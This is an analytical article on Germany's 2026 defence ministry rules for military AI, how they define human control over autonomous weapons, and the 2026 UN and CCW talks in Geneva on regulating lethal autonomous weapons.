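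Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, described the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. Experts discussed AI that helps soldiers choose targets, such as the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. They also discussed software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many participants warned that faster decisions increase the danger of escalation and civilian deaths. Many also insisted that humans must make decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

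The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants did not reach consensus on any of them, but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. Russia flatly opposed binding measures. Klare mentions no contribution from Germany.

South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly could do in its autumn session. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy argued in *AI in the Military Domain: Multilateralism at a Crossroad* (2026) that the exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent forum, but that the patchwork of existing initiatives and great powers' reluctance would make this difficult. Much of that patchwork consists of the processes that Germany preferred. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research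 added its own forum in October 2026.

Support for the older debate on autonomous weapons held up better than support for REAIM. By the end of October 2026, 163 states had backed the latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, compared with the 164 that voted for the previous one in December 2025.

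## What human control came to mean in 2026: Germany's military AI rules and the Geneva talks

Germany's April 2025 submission to the UN contained six sentences on human control. A year later, the German defence ministry (BMVg) explained the idea at much greater length in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), its internal rules on AI. The rules, numbered K-9000/102, took effect on 9 April 2026 and apply to the ministry and everything under it, including the Bundeswehr. They cover office software as well as weapons.

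The 2026 AI concept was classified at first. *AI guidelines* (2026), by the German news service Table.Briefings, reported on it in late May. According to Fersen's *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (2026), the ministry announced the concept on 12 August and released a public version the next day. According to its cover, the public version is "largely" based on the classified one, so soldiers may be working under passages that outsiders cannot read.

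The ministry wants its staff to apply the rules so that they enable responsible use of AI without substantially restricting or delaying it. Germany had made a similar point to the UN about technological progress. The EU's AI Act has little effect here because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The ministry now says explicitly that every weapon with AI components must go through a weapons review under Article 36, a subject missing from the submission. If developers retrain a system, people who were not directly involved in building it must validate it again. Any substantial change also requires a new check against the law and the NATO principles. The weapons review is separate from this check, and the ministry does not say there whether a software update requires a new review.

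### Control without interaction

The ministry cites the Paris Declaration as Germany's political commitment to "context-appropriate" human judgment and control over the use of force. It distinguishes human control from human interaction, in which a person takes part in selecting or attacking a particular target. Interaction happens "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires it. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians and civilian infrastructure, than in a city.

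This largely settles whether a person must approve each attack or may set limits in advance, which the submission had left open. The ministry prefers human involvement in each attack and treats limits set in advance as the minimum. But "whenever possible" is about as open to interpretation as the submission's "technologically possible". For example, an operator may have a working video link but need ten seconds to check a target that will disappear in five. The ministry offers no test for whether interaction was possible in such a case.

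The distinction is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement in the same section that people keep control over "critical decisions" and that AI supports decision-making without being an autonomous decision-maker. On their website, the armed forces likewise state that people should continue to take the important decisions (Bundeswehr, 2026). Yet a weapon that attacks without human interaction has to pick its target, and most people would call that a decision. The distinction is compatible with these statements only if the critical decisions are whether to launch the weapon and within what limits, and if picking a target inside those limits counts as carrying out an order. The ministry does not define "critical decisions", so this is an interpretation.

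Two details suggest that the drafters did not fully think the matter through. A passage on record-keeping requires a clearly named responsible "person or system component" for every decision. The passage is probably about tracing errors, but it fits badly with the demand elsewhere that people bear the responsibility, since no court can hold a component responsible. The text also names only five of the six NATO principles. It omits governability, under which Germany had promised the UN appropriate interaction between human and machine. The omission may be a slip, since the same sentence mentions "governance".

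### The nine conditions

According to BMVg, states have no common understanding yet of how to put human control into practice. Germany and France want all parties to the CCW to commit themselves to certain measures. In the two countries' view, people exercise control over a weapon with autonomous AI functions if, among other things, they:

- have appropriate training
- understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how it interacts with its surroundings
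- can evaluate and monitor its reliability
- can set and validate its rules of engagement
- set a precise framework for its mission, including the objective, types of target, duration and area
- ensure that it is reliable, safe and predictable, through testing and certification, and secure against unwanted access
- carry out a weapons review
- bear responsibility for the decision to use it, for the limits on its use and for any violations of international humanitarian law
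- use it only within a responsible human chain of command

People fulfil most of these conditions long before any fighting, and many would also make sense for an ordinary missile. The framework for the mission does most to restrict what an autonomous weapon can do after launch, but the ministry set no figures for its area or duration. The area could be one square kilometre or half the Baltic Sea, and the duration an hour or a week. *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* (Fersen, 2026) reports that the Red Cross considers area and duration crucial because the longer and more widely such weapons operate, the harder it is to predict whom they will hit.

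The list does not include the ability to intervene. Germany still wanted this in 2024, and even Russia's reply to the Secretary-General mentioned it. The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the parliament's research staff, includes supervision and effective means of intervention among its criteria for human control. A commander could meet all nine conditions with a weapon that nobody can call back, although the words "among other things" leave the ministry free to demand a stop function for a particular weapon.

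Software that only recommends targets also remains outside the list, which covers weapon systems. The ministry addresses such software in general terms. Staff must be able to check whether a result is plausible and recognise faulty suggestions, and in critical areas they must keep practising without AI to maintain their skills. This is more than Germany had told the UN about decision support, but it does not guarantee officers enough time to check.

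### A loitering munition over the sea

Suppose enemy missile boats threaten a convoy in the Baltic. A naval commander responds with a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then destroys it by flying into it. The enemy is jamming the radio, so the drone will have no link to the ship. The commander limits the mission to one class of missile boat, forty minutes and a ten-by-twenty-kilometre rectangle that no ferry route crosses, and checks that no civilian ships are there.

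| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the weapon may enter service | The ministry, after tests and a weapons review |
| Whether to attack, and for what purpose | The commander |
| What type of target, where and for how long | The commander |
| Whether an object on the water is a missile boat | The software |
| Which of several boats to hit, and when | The software |
| Whether to break off if the situation changes | The software, if its developers provided for this; otherwise nobody |

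If the people involved have met the nine conditions, this mission is under human control as the ministry understands it. It fits the 2025 submission only if the submission is read to mean that limits set in advance are enough. If the mission had a working radio link, the ministry would expect an operator to take part in the attack.

Even on the open sea, the easiest setting for such a weapon, the crew of one boat might surrender after twenty-five minutes. International humanitarian law forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered, and attackers must call off an attack once they learn that the target is protected. But with nobody watching, nobody would know to call it off. The commander's judgment would have been correct at launch but out of date by impact. A shorter mission in a smaller area reduces this danger, so it matters that the ministry set no upper limits on either.

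The German government told the Bundestag in April 2026 that it considers AI-supported loitering munitions necessary for credible deterrence, according to Fersen. In May the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, attended an army demonstration that featured a loitering munition from the German company Stark, as a photograph published by Table.Briefings shows. Helsing, another German manufacturer of autonomous drones, already supplies the Bundeswehr.

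The ministry also gave two examples of its own to the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, as Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen*. In the first, a ship's defences could fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves after a human had released them. This is close to the exception Germany claimed for the Patriot system in 2024. In the second, suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers could also take place without further human interaction. This goes well beyond the two settings named in the published rules, air combat and the open sea, because soldiers may be cut off in a village and suppressive fire is aimed at places where people are.

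When Eckert asked which steps of an attack a human must always decide, the ministry declined to give a general answer. A spokeswoman said the decision to use military force remains with humans and that the role of AI depends on the individual case.

### What Germany would ban

Germany supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but a footnote in the 2026 AI concept defines them very narrowly. The defence ministry agreed the definition with the foreign office. It covers a weapon if its primary purpose is to use lethal force solely against people and, "without any human influence and control", it perceives its surroundings and its own internal state, assesses the situation, decides, acts rationally, evaluates the result and learns from it.

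Fersen points out that a weapon must have all of these features at once to meet the definition, and asks which existing or planned device does. It is hard to think of one. The loitering munition over the Baltic falls outside the definition because it attacks boats, even though their crews may die. A drone that targets individual soldiers is excluded once a commander has set its area and duration, since that is human influence. A weapon whose software stays the same during the mission is also excluded, because it does not learn.

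The requirement that the weapon learns is particularly odd, because elsewhere in the rules the ministry generally wants machine learning kept separate from a system's operation, so that the system does not end up in an undefined state. The Bundeswehr has thus largely ruled out weapons that learn in action, whether or not a treaty bans them. The definition Germany gave the UN in 2024 included neither learning nor the restriction to weapons used solely against people.

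Most other definitions are much broader. Under the usual one, which the Bundestag paper gives, a weapon is a LAWS if nobody directs or confirms each attack, so the munition over the Baltic counts. A German diplomat and a campaigner can therefore both demand a ban on LAWS but disagree about nearly every weapon an army might buy.

Germany has a reasonable case for not basing a ban on the broad definition. Air defence systems and the devices that protect tanks from incoming rockets also select and attack targets by themselves, and armies have used them for years. But the two-tier approach already allows for such systems. The research staff say its ban would cover unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people. Germany's definition would leave most of those weapons to regulation.

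The government's answer to the Bundestag in April follows the same logic. As Fersen summarises it, the government distinguishes between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It wants to ban only the fully autonomous ones. A weapon that meets the nine conditions counts as under human control, so the ban would not cover it.

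### The debate in Germany

Some specialists had wanted official rules for years. In an earlier essay, the political scientist Frank Sauer complained that Germany had no up-to-date, binding strategy for using autonomous weapons, while the United States had issued a directive in 2012 and France had adopted the report of an ethics commission. In July 2026 he and Vanessa Vohs, both at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, welcomed the 2026 AI concept in an article for the journal *Internationale Politik*. According to Fersen, the article was headed "Bye bye, human in the loop" and praised the rules as up to date. "Human in the loop" is the older formula, under which a weapon cannot attack until a person approves.

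The ministry argues for more autonomy because it expects opponents to hand decisions about attacks increasingly to machines, which would make the battlefield faster and deadlier. It also wants its staff to weigh the risks of not using AI, such as being inferior to enemy forces, and notes that people are sometimes slower and more prone to error than AI systems.

Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an anti-militarist research group, objected in August that the rules contained no guardrails or clear restrictions, Fersen reports. He also argued that the literature very rarely distinguishes between control and interaction, and that in German the distinction comes almost entirely from one of the two scholars who praised it. He added that the journal's publisher receives funding from Airbus and Helsing. The funding is relevant but does not show that Sauer and Vohs are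 wrong. Marischka is partly right about guardrails. Weapons reviews and mission limits are real restrictions, but the conditions do not rule out any type of target or setting.

Fersen writes for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a group named after a Social Democratic politician. He mainly objects that a person who sets a framework chooses categories of target, and no longer the individual whom the weapon finds and attacks. This is true, but it also applies to some older weapons. A gunner who shells a trench does not choose individuals either, and a naval mine explodes under whichever ship sets it off. The gunner does know roughly where and when the shell will land, whereas a commander who launches a loitering munition knows only the area and the period. The objection is therefore strongest for long missions over large areas, and weak for a ship's defences that fire at incoming missiles for a few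 minutes.

He also recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The example is a good argument for human judgment in nuclear command, even when it is slower than a machine's, but a weaker one for human judgment on a ship with seconds to stop a missile.

The 2026 rules are less of a break with earlier policy than Eckert suggests. In 2020 the government told the Bundestag that a human must decide, control and answer for the use of a weapon "with its limits and conditions". A commander who sets those limits and then launches the weapon arguably satisfies that wording too. By 2021 German diplomats also held that constant physical control was not strictly necessary. In 2026 the ministry went further by making this view part of its rules for the armed forces and saying openly that some attacks need no human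 interaction.

### Geneva in September and November

Germany had hoped the expert group on autonomous weapons would finish by the end of 2025, but the group's work continued until its mandate ran out in September 2026. In March 2026, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said progress was urgent, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. The 128 parties to the treaty then had six months left to agree on a non-binding text by consensus.

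On 25 August, shortly before the last session, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged states to open formal negotiations on restrictions in November. Wiegold (2026) noted in *UN und Rotes Kreuz dringen auf Regeln für autonome Waffensysteme* that the experts' debate had already established context-dependent human control as an important element of any rules, and that the Bundeswehr had included it in its AI concept.

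The parties reached agreement early on 5 September, after negotiating through the night. According to Fersen, the United States and Russia had pressed for softer wording until the end, and the Americans mainly wanted latitude on how people exercise their judgment. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that changes made in the last hours had considerably diluted three years of work, weakening both the definition of an autonomous weapon and the safeguards for civilians.

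Germany did not object to the text. Eckert reported that Germany argued in Geneva that a human does not need permanent direct control over a weapon, a position that left armed forces considerable freedom. This matches the 2026 AI concept but differs from Germany's demand of May 2024 that people be "continuously able to exercise control". It is also closer to the American wish for flexibility than Germany's support for a treaty might suggest. Unlike the United States and Russia, Germany wanted the ban on fully autonomous weapons to be legally binding.

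The September report became the basis for the treaty's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The conference had to decide whether more than ten years of non-binding talks would lead to treaty negotiations, and a single state could block the decision. Two weeks earlier, the Bundestag's research staff had called a binding protocol unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed it. During the conference, Marxsen (2026) argued in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that states still needed to define the concept of human control more precisely and that Germany should push hard for international regulation.

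The conference ended in a minimal consensus. States intend to set international limits on autonomous weapons but have not settled when or how, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026). Critics called the result disappointing. Until those limits are set, the German defence ministry can largely rewrite its own conditions for human control, though existing treaties still impose duties such as the weapons review. The ministry has already told its staff to review ethical principles continually, adapt them if necessary, and take into account that norms may shift during crises and conflicts.
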